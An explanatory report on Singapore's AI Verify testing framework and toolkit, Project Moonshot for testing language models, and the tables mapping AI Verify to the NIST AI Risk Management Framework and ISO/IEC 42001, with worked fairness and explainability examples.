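# Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework, Its Crosswalks to NIST and ISO Standards, and the Singapore Consensus

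## Who built AI Verify, and why Singapore sought common ground with other countries' frameworks

AI Verify is a voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing artificial intelligence systems. Singapore's government launched it as a pilot in May 2022, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The framework is a checklist organised under 11 governance principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. The toolkit runs technical tests on an AI system, records an organisation's answers to the checklist and produces a report for customers or business partners.

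Singapore then spent several years connecting AI Verify to others' frameworks. It published tables matching the checklist to US government guidance and an international standard, started a programme for testing by outside firms, and brought scientists together to agree on research priorities for AI safety.

### The bodies behind it

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does most of this work. It is a statutory board, a government agency with its own act of Parliament, and its job is to grow Singapore's digital economy and regulate parts of it. IMDA developed AI Verify with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, according to *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit* (2022), the launch announcement from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy. Ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore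 Airlines, had already tried the pilot version or commented on it. The ministry said companies would test their own systems, the toolkit would check the companies' claims about those systems, and a good report would not guarantee that a system was free from bias or other risks.

In June 2023 IMDA released the code for anyone to use and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a government release published by Microsoft, lists seven "premier members" that were to set the Foundation's direction: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company linked to the state investor Temasek. More than 50 other organisations joined as general members. The Foundation's page *About the Foundation* describes it as a not-for-profit that offers a neutral platform, and also as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. The platform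 can be neutral in the sense of being open to everyone, but it can hardly be independent of the government, which owns the Foundation, or of the technology industry, which helps to steer it.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which came later, studies how to test AI, while the AI Verify Foundation maintains tools that companies apply to their own products. IMDA gave the institute's title to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), on 22 May 2024, as NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) records. The centre has drawn on a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation since October 2022. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA makes the policy and deals with other governments, while the centre leads the technical work. That work includes joint exercises with foreign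 institutes, such as a study with South Korea of how AI agents leak data during routine tasks. In its joint tests, the institute has used Moonshot, an open-source program for testing large language models that Singapore developed through the AI Verify Foundation.

### The American guidance and the international standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issued its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 to guide any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, summarises it in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*. The framework's core has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, for example, a bank that screens loan applications with AI would record who applies and how a wrong refusal would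 harm them. Under Measure it would compare error rates between groups of applicants, and under Manage it would decide what to do about a gap and monitor whether it closes. Govern covers standing arrangements, such as who at the bank is responsible for this work and under which policy. Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, and a companion playbook suggests actions for them. Organisations can adopt as much or as little of the framework as they like, and NIST issues no certificate to those that follow it.

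The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose joint AI committee is called SC 42, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers the "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. Annex A lists reference controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. Adoption is also voluntary, but the text consists of requirements, so an outside certification body can audit an organisation against them and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified company can still release a model that performs badly.

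### What a crosswalk claims

A crosswalk is a table that shows which items in one framework correspond to which items in another.

| Framework A, a checklist for AI products | Framework B, a guide to managing AI risk |
|---|---|
| A3. Record where the training data came from | B7. Document the sources of all training data |
| A5. Name a person who can switch the system off | B2. Assign responsibility for AI risks and train the staff who hold it |

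The two items in the first row ask for the same thing in different words, while those in the second row only overlap. A company with a named person and no training programme has satisfied A5 but only part of B2. The table presents both rows alike because a crosswalk doesn't distinguish between kinds of relationship. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guidance on mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, defines a crosswalk as a statement that two concepts are related, with no account of how. It also offers more informative styles, in which the mapper marks one item as equal to another, as a subset of it, or as helping to achieve it. With a bare crosswalk, it warns, users save a little time but still have to read both documents. FPF describes the purpose of the Singapore–NIST table more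 strongly, as guidance on how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. That implies at least partial equivalence, which a company would have to check row by row.

Mutual recognition concerns results rather than texts, because one authority accepts what another has already tested or certified. Singapore has done this for the security of household devices. Under an agreement described in *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), a smart camera with a Level 3 Singapore label counts in South Korea as meeting the "Basic" level of the Korean scheme, and Singapore accepts Korean certificates in return. The manufacturer avoids paying for the same tests twice. Such agreements last only as long as both schemes do. CSA's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* explains that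 a similar agreement with Finland ended on 1 August 2025 because the Finnish agency had closed its scheme.

Governments usually concede less than this. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) found that in the typical agreement, the importing country keeps all its own rules and only trusts laboratories in the exporting country to test against them. Even a signed agreement may not be fully used. Of the six sectors in the agreement between the United States and the European Union, only two were operating when the paper was written, and these covered about a fifth of the trade that the parties had expected.

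When AI Verify started, it set no pass mark, so foreign regulators had only a company's report on itself and no pass-or-fail result to accept.

### The case for compatible rules, and a less flattering reading

Singapore, unlike the European Union, cannot write rules for AI and expect foreign companies to follow them for the sake of its market. Its ministers tend to talk instead about keeping access to foreign technology. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, who launched AI Verify in 2022, told a panel in India that a small state caught between larger powers has to remain a "trusted node", where companies can keep obtaining the most advanced foreign technology because its suppliers do not fear misuse (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, 2026). The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, adds that approaches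 abroad are moving apart, with comprehensive regulation in the EU and a turn to deregulation in the United States, and concludes that partners able to work across such divides have become more valuable. A framework that fitted only one of these approaches would not help Singapore much in that role.

The other official reason is cost. Singapore hosts multinationals that operate across the region, and a company that answers to several countries would rather prepare its evidence once. In *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*, Teo discussed a Southeast Asian agreement on digital trade and compared the problem to aviation, where every country has built its own airport but an airport is of little use unless planes can fly on to the next one. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data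 flows* (2026) reports her argument that burdensome restrictions make it harder for small firms to expand, and her promise to align AI governance across the region when Singapore chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027.

*Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* reports that Derek Ho, a privacy officer at Mastercard, said Singapore's attention to NIST and ISO lets a business apply one set of controls in many countries and expand without creating a separate governance structure for each. He did not say how much this saves.

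Singapore considered compatibility with other frameworks from the start. The MDDI announcement of May 2022 mentioned work with the US Department of Commerce and with SC 42, before NIST had published the AI RMF.

The same record supports a less flattering reading, in which voluntary tools mainly help to attract investment and give the government something to cite while it puts off binding rules. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) does not go that far, but it offers some support for this reading. It interprets Singapore's first AI governance framework, launched at Davos in 2019, partly as a signal that the country was "open for business" and partly as a claim to early leadership that came with some minimum standards. It calls the overall approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences companies without binding them. In the June 2023 release on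 the Microsoft site, the government said that it did not then intend to regulate AI in general, and cautioned that strongly interventionist rules could hold back innovation. Josh Lee, who heads FPF's work in the Asia-Pacific, told Andrews that if Singapore moved too quickly, companies could take advantage of different rules elsewhere and the country might lose growth.

The government, however, was open about delaying regulation. In 2023 it argued that regulation works only once technical tools and standards exist to support it, and it presented AI Verify and similar projects as groundwork. It has also passed laws against specific dangers it saw, such as deepfakes in elections, and by 2026 it was assessing whether Singapore needed a general AI law.

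Singapore may have wanted both to attract investment and to make its rules compatible with other countries', and official statements can't show how much each motive mattered because a government with either aim would say much the same things. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) credits AI Verify with making frameworks interoperable across markets and, a few lines later, warns against guidelines that unintentionally restrict innovation. The behaviour of other organisations would be more informative. Compliance costs fall only when somebody accepts the work a company has already done, for example when a customer drops its own questionnaire or an auditor takes the AI Verify report as evidence, whereas a long list of members would be enough to send a signal to investors.

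### Five levels of uptake

It helps, then, to separate five things that people can mean when they say that others have "adopted" Singapore's work.

1. Endorsement or membership: an organisation praises the work or joins the body behind it. When Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, commends the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 on the page AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, that is an endorsement. It changes nothing in the standard.
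2. Trial: an organisation runs the tools on a system of its own once or twice, usually in a pilot with the government's help.
3. Routine use: the organisation applies them to each new system as part of its ordinary work, with nobody from IMDA in the room.
4. Reliance: a buyer, an auditor or a regulator makes a decision on the strength of the result. A hospital that chose between two suppliers by their AI Verify reports would be relying on them.
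5. Incorporation: a standards body or a legislature takes the content into a standard or a law.

The levels don't have to be reached in order. For example, a standards committee can borrow from a framework that few companies run, and a company can use one every week without any customer asking to see the report. The official case for compatible rules depends most on the fourth and fifth levels, where one party can rely on another's work instead of doing its own.

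Official accounts do not always distinguish between interest and participation. In the June 2023 release, the government wrote that the AI Verify pilot had "attracted the interest of" over 50 companies. Two years later, IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* described more than 50 companies as "participating".

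## What AI Verify checks and how its tests work

IMDA uses the term "process checks" for the items on the AI Verify checklist and "technical tests" for the measurements the toolkit runs on the AI system. Staff need a document to support each "Yes" on the checklist.

### From the 2022 pilot to generative AI

The pilot version of 25 May 2022 covered only eight of the 11 principles. According to MDDI's *Background on Singapore’s AI Governance Work*, an annex to the launch announcement, IMDA wanted at least one principle from each of five broad groups and preferred those for which open-source tools or established methods already existed. It left out security and data governance, which other certification schemes already covered, and the principle on society and the environment. The software handled only classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default",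 and regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. It accepted models of up to about two gigabytes.

By the time IMDA released the code on 7 June 2023, the checklist covered all 11 principles, but the tests still worked only on supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. ChatGPT had been public for half a year, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) warned that the toolkit could not test generative AI.

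To cover language models, IMDA released Project Moonshot, a separate testing program, in May 2024 and published a revised checklist for both traditional and generative AI on 29 May 2025. In April 2025, the Foundation added Veritas, a set of assessments for financial firms, to the original toolkit. Veritas is built around the requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator.

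A company's choice of software therefore depends on what it has built. A bank with a credit-scoring model can use the AI Verify toolkit for both the checklist and the tests. A bank with a chatbot runs its tests in Moonshot and fills in the checklist in another web application or a spreadsheet. Version 2.0 of the toolkit still tracks the 85 process checks of the 2023 edition, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*.

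### One process check from start to finish

Each checklist item has four parts: a principle, an outcome the organisation should achieve, a process for achieving it and evidence that the process exists. Process check 1.1.1 in the AI Verify Foundation's 2025 text is a typical example.

- **Principle:** transparency, meaning that people affected by an AI system get enough information to understand its results.
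- **Outcome 1.1:** the organisation informs users and other affected people about the system's purpose, limitations and risks in an accessible way. It may hold back what would compromise its intellectual property, safety or the integrity of the system.
- **Process 1.1.1:** the organisation designs an in-house policy on how it communicates with consumers, with charts or other aids for people without technical knowledge.
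- **Evidence:** the policy document.

Suppose that a lender uses a model to screen loan applications. Its compliance officer writes a policy requiring the application form to mention the model, refusal letters to give the main reasons, and call-centre staff to have a script for questions. For the related check under outcome 1.1, she ticks "Yes" (the other options are "No" and "N/A") and enters the policy's name in the comments box. The software copies her answer into the final report. If she had ticked "No", the lender could still have completed the assessment, but the report would have listed outcome 1.1 among those it had not fully implemented, with a suggestion to ask users whether they were getting enough information.

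Check 1.1.1 establishes that a policy exists, while other checks cover what applicants are told. For 1.1.2, the lender needs proof that it told people it uses AI, and for 1.1.4, proof that it told them which factors led to a decision. For 1.1.3, which applies only to generative AI, the suggested evidence is interviews or observed sessions to find out whether people misunderstand what they are dealing with. Such evidence could reveal that nobody reads a notice, but for most of the checklist a document is enough.

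### How the checks are spread over the principles

The AI Verify Foundation currently lists 106 checks on its website. The table compares them with the 85 in its *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a dummy report on an invented company's credit-risk model.

| Principle | What it concerns | June 2023 | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling people about the system | 8 | 15 |
| Explainability | Understanding what drives its decisions | 1 | 1 |
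| Reproducibility | Getting consistent results that others can replicate | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | Assessing and reducing harm | 9 | 17 |
| Security | Protecting models and data from intruders | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | Coping with unexpected or hostile input | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | Knowing where data came from and how good it is | 4 | 4 |
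| Accountability | Assigning responsibility inside the organisation | 8 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Letting people review and override the system | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Considering wider effects | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **85** | **106** |

The full 2025 text contains 11 fairness items, so IMDA has not cut back on fairness, as the table might suggest. Five of these items, such as choosing a fairness metric and deciding which groups to compare, apply only to traditional AI. The other six apply to generative AI. The full text has 112 numbered items in total, 104 of them for generative AI, and the website's figures mostly match the generative items. They differ on society and the environment, for example, where the full text has only two items and the website has six.

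The items are unevenly spread mostly because some areas had more existing practice to draw on. Security and accountability have long histories of audit, covering things such as access controls, incident plans and staff training, so items for them are easy to write. Four of the 17 safety items are about keeping a service running when part of it fails, and one of these is to have a backup server. Explainability has a single item because engineers have few accepted ways of explaining a language model's output. The 2025 text acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain why an opaque model gave a particular answer.

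Some of the spread is just editing. Two robustness items, 6.3.1 and 6.4.1, ask for the same evidence in the same words.

So the counts are a poor guide to importance, and adding up the answers can mislead. A total gives a check on a backup server the same weight as one on a full round of safety testing. A company that answered "Yes" to 100 of the 106 checks and "No" to all six on fairness would still score 94%.

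AI Verify is largely a checklist about management. Only five of the 112 items in the 2025 text are technical tests. The rest call for documents, though some of these are records of tests that the company has run by its own methods.

### How the toolkit tests traditional AI

The toolkit tests a model as a black box, feeding it data and examining the outputs without looking at its internal workings. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, a company can upload a model built with any of six common programming libraries, including scikit-learn, PyTorch and XGBoost, or connect the toolkit to a running model built with anything else. Both options work only for data in tables. To test a model that classifies images, the company has to upload it together with the code that prepares the images. Everything runs on the company's own computers, so its customer data stays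 within the company.

The main explainability test uses SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a team with the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

A model might predict default risk from two inputs, income and loan amount. Without either input, its prediction for any applicant is the average risk, 20%. For one applicant, income alone raises the prediction to 30%, loan amount alone raises it to 25%, and the two together raise it to 45%. Income adds 10 points if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 15 points. Loan amount adds 5 or 15, so its share is 10. The two shares add up to 25 points, the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

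The toolkit combines the size of these shares across the test data and draws a bar for each input. It also offers two methods that show how a single input affects predictions. To draw a partial dependence plot, the toolkit gives every applicant the same income, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes. The accumulated local effects method adds up the changes in prediction over small steps in the input, which avoids testing the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

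None of these methods can show whether a model should use an input. The eight inputs charted in the sample report include gender and race, but the commentary under the chart is about how much of the list the company should share with its stakeholders and does not single out race.

**Robustness.** For tabular data, the toolkit runs a "boundary attack", which searches for small changes to a record that alter the model's answer. For images, it applies distortions such as blur. It then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data. In the sample report, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. The accompanying text calls this a large drop and recommends adding noise to the training data, but it doesn't comment on the original 50%, which can be as bad as tossing a coin for a yes-or-no prediction.

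The sample report is 71 pages long. A summary near the front lists 32 checks answered "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable", and three out of three technical tests "successfully run". "Successfully run" means only that the software finished, not that the results were good, and the three tests include the robustness test with the 24-point drop. For each principle, the report then gives a chart of the answers, a list of outcomes not fully implemented and standard text on what this means. An annex reproduces the whole checklist with the company's comments.

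The standard text can overstate what a company's answers show. The invented company ticked "Yes" for the only check on society and the environment, so its report states that it "has considered the broader implications of the AI system".

Companies can also design their own reports. AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* describes a blank canvas on which the user places charts page by page, and the chosen charts determine which tests and checks are needed. A supplier could therefore leave out unfavourable results. The Foundation guards against this in its sample report by reserving the term "AI Verify Reports" for unmodified output that follows the framework.

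### A fairness test worked through

Before the toolkit can measure fairness, the company has to choose the data, the groups to compare and the error rate to compare them by. The toolkit offers eight such metrics for classification models and a decision tree for choosing among them. The 2025 text lists religion, nationality, gender and race as examples of groups and refers companies to national rules such as the UK's Equality Act.

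In a hypothetical test, the lender runs its model on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them under 30. The model predicts who will default, and the lender intends to refuse loans to anyone the model flags.

| | 30 and over | Under 30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 600 | |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 | |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 400 | |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 160 | 320 | |
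| **False positive rate** (wrongly flagged ÷ all who repaid) | 10% | 26.7% | 16.7 points |
| **False negative rate** (missed defaulters ÷ all who defaulted) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| **False discovery rate** (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

A borrower under 30 who would repay is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as an older borrower who would also repay. Yet if the lender selects the false discovery rate, one of the two metrics in the sample report, the toolkit will find no gap between the age groups. That result makes some sense for the lender, because a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but very little for a young person with good credit.

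Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it removed the errors. If *p* is the share of a group that defaults, the three rates are tied together:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

When two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model with the same false discovery rate (FDR) and false negative rate (FNR) for both groups must have unequal false positive rates. Here, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 for the older group and 0.667 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.267 for the younger group. AI Verify leaves the company to decide which kind of equality matters.

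If the lender selected the false positive rate, its report would show a bar for each age group, the gap of 0.167 and a note that the ideal gap is close to zero. According to the sample report, a company that finds its gap negligible and acceptable does not need to do anything further. Otherwise, it should look for bias in the data, review the model or correct the model's output.

The report would not include an explanation of the gap or a finding that the lender discriminates or has broken a law. The fairness pages of the sample report also have no margin of error, which would matter a great deal if the data included 30 young borrowers instead of 1,000. The test data is incomplete too, because the lender knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. Anyone it refused in the past is missing, so the model could treat such people badly without this showing in the results.

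### Project Moonshot, for language models

These methods do not work well on a chatbot, because it answers in free text and there are no correct answers to compare with its replies until somebody writes them. Project Moonshot provides sets of questions with answers, and tools for attacking a model with hostile prompts. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), a law firm's note, dates the first public test version to 31 May 2024.

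The user first connects Moonshot to a model. Connecting to a model from a large provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic takes only an access key, while a company with its own application writes a short piece of connecting code. The AI Verify Foundation describes the benchmarks as "exam questions". Each dataset pairs prompts with correct answers. A "recipe" combines datasets with a prompt template and a metric for scoring the replies, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes. Some of the benchmarks are widely used internationally, such as Google's BigBench, and some are more specialised, including tests of Tamil and of medical knowledge.

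AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of a question with local content, in which the model must judge whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The statement is false because nasi lemak is Malay, but a model trained mostly on American and European text might well answer incorrectly.

Moonshot converts the results into a mark on a graded scale, according to *Project Moonshot*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The mark is easy to read but can seem more precise than it is. If a chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%. The Foundation advises reading scores with such intervals and examining each failure. Individual failures matter because a wrong answer about a drug dose is more worrying than one about a rice dish.

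Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In Moonshot, a tester can type a hostile prompt once, send it to several applications and compare the replies. Because this is slow and depends on the tester's ingenuity, Moonshot also includes attack modules, which generate hostile prompts automatically using techniques from published research. Red-teaming results are harder to summarise than benchmark scores, because an attack can prove that a weakness exists but may fail only because the tester gave up too soon.

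The current version, as IMDA describes it, covers four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These come from IMDA's starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. Developers can set Moonshot to run automatically whenever they change an application, so they can test it repeatedly, not just once before launch. IMDA designed the first batch of tests for applications that answer questions. A question-and-answer test would probably miss damage done by an AI agent that moves money or edits files, because everything the agent writes could still be polite and accurate.

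The revised checklist connects to Moonshot at a few points. For robustness, the company adds typing errors or synonyms to the benchmark questions and checks whether the score falls. For safety and fairness, it runs benchmarks and red-teaming, and its own product managers or risk staff decide whether the scores are acceptable.

### The case for and against having no pass mark

IMDA left that decision to companies because in 2022 nobody knew where a pass mark should be. OECD's *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article that presents the Singaporean agencies' case, describes AI testing as "still nascent". Businesses would set their own benchmarks at first. As more of them used the tools, IMDA would work with them on acceptable levels for each industry and use, then offer the results to international standards bodies. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify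 to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* says one of the pilot's aims was to start gathering industry consensus on metrics and thresholds. The article also makes the simpler argument that self-testing keeps models and data inside the company.

Three years later, the 2025 text still contained no such thresholds, and it had dropped a numerical limit that was in the 2023 checklist. Under the 2023 checklist, a company testing whether its model gave consistent results was to check that 95% of the differences between two runs fell within 1.96 standard deviations. The 2025 version refers instead to the "accepted limits of the AI system owner", which leaves the limit entirely to the company. There is a fair technical reason for dropping the old rule, since it assumed normally distributed numbers and a chatbot produces sentences.

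Many other jurisdictions also use self-assessment, as Singapore does with AI Verify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Governments tended to name similar kinds of checks but differed on whether to state thresholds.

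Under this design, a company can do well by thoroughly documenting a poor system. The lender in the example could have a written procedure for choosing fairness metrics, a list of sensitive characteristics, monthly monitoring and complete logs. It would truthfully answer "Yes" to check after check while still refusing more than a quarter of the young applicants who would have repaid. A small firm with a better model but little documentation would get a worse-looking report. The lender also controls what the toolkit measures, because it picks the test data, the groups and the metric, and it can mark a check as not applicable.

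Supporters of the design can reply that outsiders can check the evidence. The AI Verify Foundation lists external auditors among the framework's intended users, and it built the toolkit for independent testing as well as self-assessment. A "Yes" in AI Verify is also more specific than a general promise to be responsible, because it commits the company to having a particular document that an auditor can ask to see. An auditor with the same model and data can also rerun the technical tests. The OECD article already described a role for independent testers and for certification bodies that would approve their reports.

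This is a good safeguard against companies lying, but it helps less when a company reports accurately on a bad system. An auditor who visited the lender would find the files in order and the gap still at 16.7 points, and she would have no basis in the framework for judging whether that was too large. The lender can also refuse the audit. When the Foundation began accrediting testing firms, it covered only technical testing and left out process audits, although most of the checklist concerns processes.

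A single pass mark for every system would still be a mistake. The loan example shows that when groups default at different rates, no model can have small gaps on every fairness metric unless it makes almost no errors. A 24-point fall in accuracy under attack is also more serious for a system that reads X-rays than for a film recommender. Neither argument rules out thresholds that vary by industry and use, which IMDA originally planned.

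In the meantime, IMDA could take the smaller step of asking each company to write down its own limit before it runs a test, and print that limit beside the result in the report. Companies following check 7.9.1 of the 2025 text already need fairness thresholds, because the check involves monitoring for breaches of them after launch. If reports included each company's limits, a bank choosing between two suppliers could see what each had considered acceptable and whether it had kept to it. Currently, the bank has to set its own limit and make sure that both suppliers measured the same thing.

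## How AI Verify was mapped to the NIST frameworks

Two tables connect AI Verify to NIST's guidance. The first, from October 2023, covers the AI RMF as a whole. The second, from May 2025, covers the Generative AI Profile, a supplement in which NIST suggests how to apply the AI RMF to systems such as chatbots. A company can use either table to look up which of its AI Verify documents would help it follow NIST's guidance. How much work this saves depends on how closely the paired items match and on whether the company has the edition of the checklist that the table refers to.

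### How the first crosswalk came about

When IMDA launched AI Verify in 2022, NIST was still organising public working groups on its own framework. FPF reports that the two agencies then began working together under the Singapore–U.S. Partnership for Growth and Innovation, a programme of economic cooperation between the two governments.

Singapore announced the completed joint mapping on 13 October 2023, during the first US–Singapore dialogue on critical and emerging technologies in Washington. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), it was the first that either government had completed with another government. NIST had already mapped the AI RMF to texts from the OECD and the European Union, but had done so alone.

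The ministry described the two frameworks as "interoperable" and expected companies to save on compliance, though it did not estimate how much. On the same day, the two governments held a roundtable with businesses and announced plans for an AI Governance Group and for joint research on testing and certification. MDDI counted the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the agency that wrote the checklist, among the seven companies that represented Singapore's business community at the roundtable.

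### Nineteen categories, matched many to many

The table by NIST (2023) and IMDA lists the AI Verify items that correspond to each of the 19 categories of the AI RMF. Six categories are under Govern, five under Map, and four each under Measure and Manage. Each category has matches under at least four of the checklist's principles.

The matching is many-to-many because NIST sorted its guidance by what an organisation does about risk, while IMDA sorted its checklist by the qualities a system should have. A lender deals with fairness when it writes a policy, compares error rates and responds to a complaint, so fairness items appear in rows under Govern, Measure and Manage. A single check can also appear in more than one row. FPF points to check 9.1.1, an accountability item that appears in the rows on a culture of risk awareness and on engagement with outsiders.

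The length of an item's number shows how much of the checklist the two agencies thought relevant. For example, "Fairness 7.4.2" refers to one process check, while "Fairness 7.6" refers to every check under outcome 7.6.

Some rows list so many items that they are little help. For GOVERN 4, which concerns a culture that "considers and communicates AI risk", the table lists nine fairness outcomes, six safety outcomes, three transparency outcomes and one accountability check. A company could document all of these and still have employees who are afraid to report a problem.

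FPF describes a mapping to the AI RMF's categories and subcategories, but the published table maps only to the 19 categories. NIST's detailed outcomes are in the 72 subcategories, so the company has to work out for itself which of its documents belongs to which subcategory.

### What a lender gets from the MEASURE 2 row

In the MEASURE 2 category, an organisation evaluates its AI system for trustworthy characteristics. The category's row in the table has 30 entries, drawn from all 11 principles of AI Verify. This coverage is thorough as far as paperwork is concerned.

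Suppose the lender from the earlier example, whose model screens loan applications, has answered "Yes" to all of these items and has a document for each. An American investor now asks how the lender has dealt with MEASURE 2. NIST divides this category into 13 subcategories, and the lender's documents would only partly cover some of them.

| Part of MEASURE 2 | What the lender can show from its process checks | What it still needs |
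|---|---|---|
| 2.3, performance in conditions like those of real use | A written testing procedure | Results for the kind of applicants it now receives |
| 2.9, explanation of the model and its output | Its reasons for choosing this type of model | An explanation that loan officers can apply to a case |
| 2.11, fairness and bias | A procedure for choosing metrics and a list of groups to compare | The measured gap between groups, and a judgement of it |
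| 2.13, whether the measurements themselves work | No document aimed at this question | A check on its test data, which leaves out everyone it refused in the past |

The missing pieces are mostly evaluation results, which MEASURE 2 covers. A process check usually establishes only that the lender has a method for evaluating its model. The lender comes closer to what NIST describes if its documents include its own test records, but the investor can't tell from the table whether they do.

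### Technical tests outside the 2023 table

The toolkit could supply some of those results, but the 2023 table covers only process checks. According to FPF, the table leaves out the toolkit's tests because the AI RMF has no equivalent testing software to map them to.

This is a reasonable rule for a table that pairs like with like, and it doesn't make the test results useless to a company following NIST. FPF gives two examples from the playbook that accompanies the AI RMF:

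- For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests explaining a system by several methods, one of which is to measure the importance of each input. The lender could attach the toolkit's SHAP chart.
- For MEASURE 2.11, NIST suggests comparing performance across groups with metrics such as error-rate equality. The lender could attach its false positive rates for the two age groups.

The second attachment would cover only part of NIST's suggestion, which also includes differences within groups and people who belong to more than one group. A lender that compares borrowers by age alone would miss that its model treats young women worse than young men. Neither NIST nor AI Verify limits how large a gap can be, so a lender that fully follows both frameworks still has to decide whether its own gap is acceptable.

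NIST has since started to fill the gap on its side of the table. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST released a draft of its TEVV-Athlon Framework in August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. The framework is a four-stage method for organisations to design their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems. If NIST finalises it, a future crosswalk could match AI Verify's technical tests to its stages, although AI Verify runs tests and the NIST method helps organisations design them.

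### The 2025 table, action by action

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is much more detailed than the framework it supplements. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests actions for dealing with them. Each action has a code. For example, GV-1.3-007 is the seventh action under subcategory 1.3 of Govern.

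The table in NIST (2025) matches these actions to AI Verify one at a time. It lists 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Every action is matched to at least one AI Verify item, and 160 are matched to exactly one. A company can therefore look up the AI Verify checks for a specific action that NIST suggests, which the 2023 table did not allow.

NIST seems to have had a smaller part in this table. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which lists both tables, names NIST as the provider of the 2023 table and "Singapore / IMDA" as the provider of the 2025 one. NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk describes the AI RMF accurately. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either text fully covers the other. IMDA's copy, *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 28 May 2025, one day before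 IMDA published its revised checklist.

Read from Singapore's side, the coverage is patchier. Of the 112 items in the revised checklist, 58 appear somewhere in the table.

| Principle | Items in the 2025 checklist | Items matched to at least one NIST action |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 5 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 |
| Safety | 17 | 13 |
| Security | 14 | 13 |
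| Robustness | 10 | 3 |
| Fairness | 11 | 5 |
| Data governance | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 16 | 9 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 1 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **112** | **58** |

Reproducibility, which featured in 11 of the 19 rows in 2023, no longer appears. Human oversight featured in 13 rows in 2023 and now has only one item, which is matched to one action.

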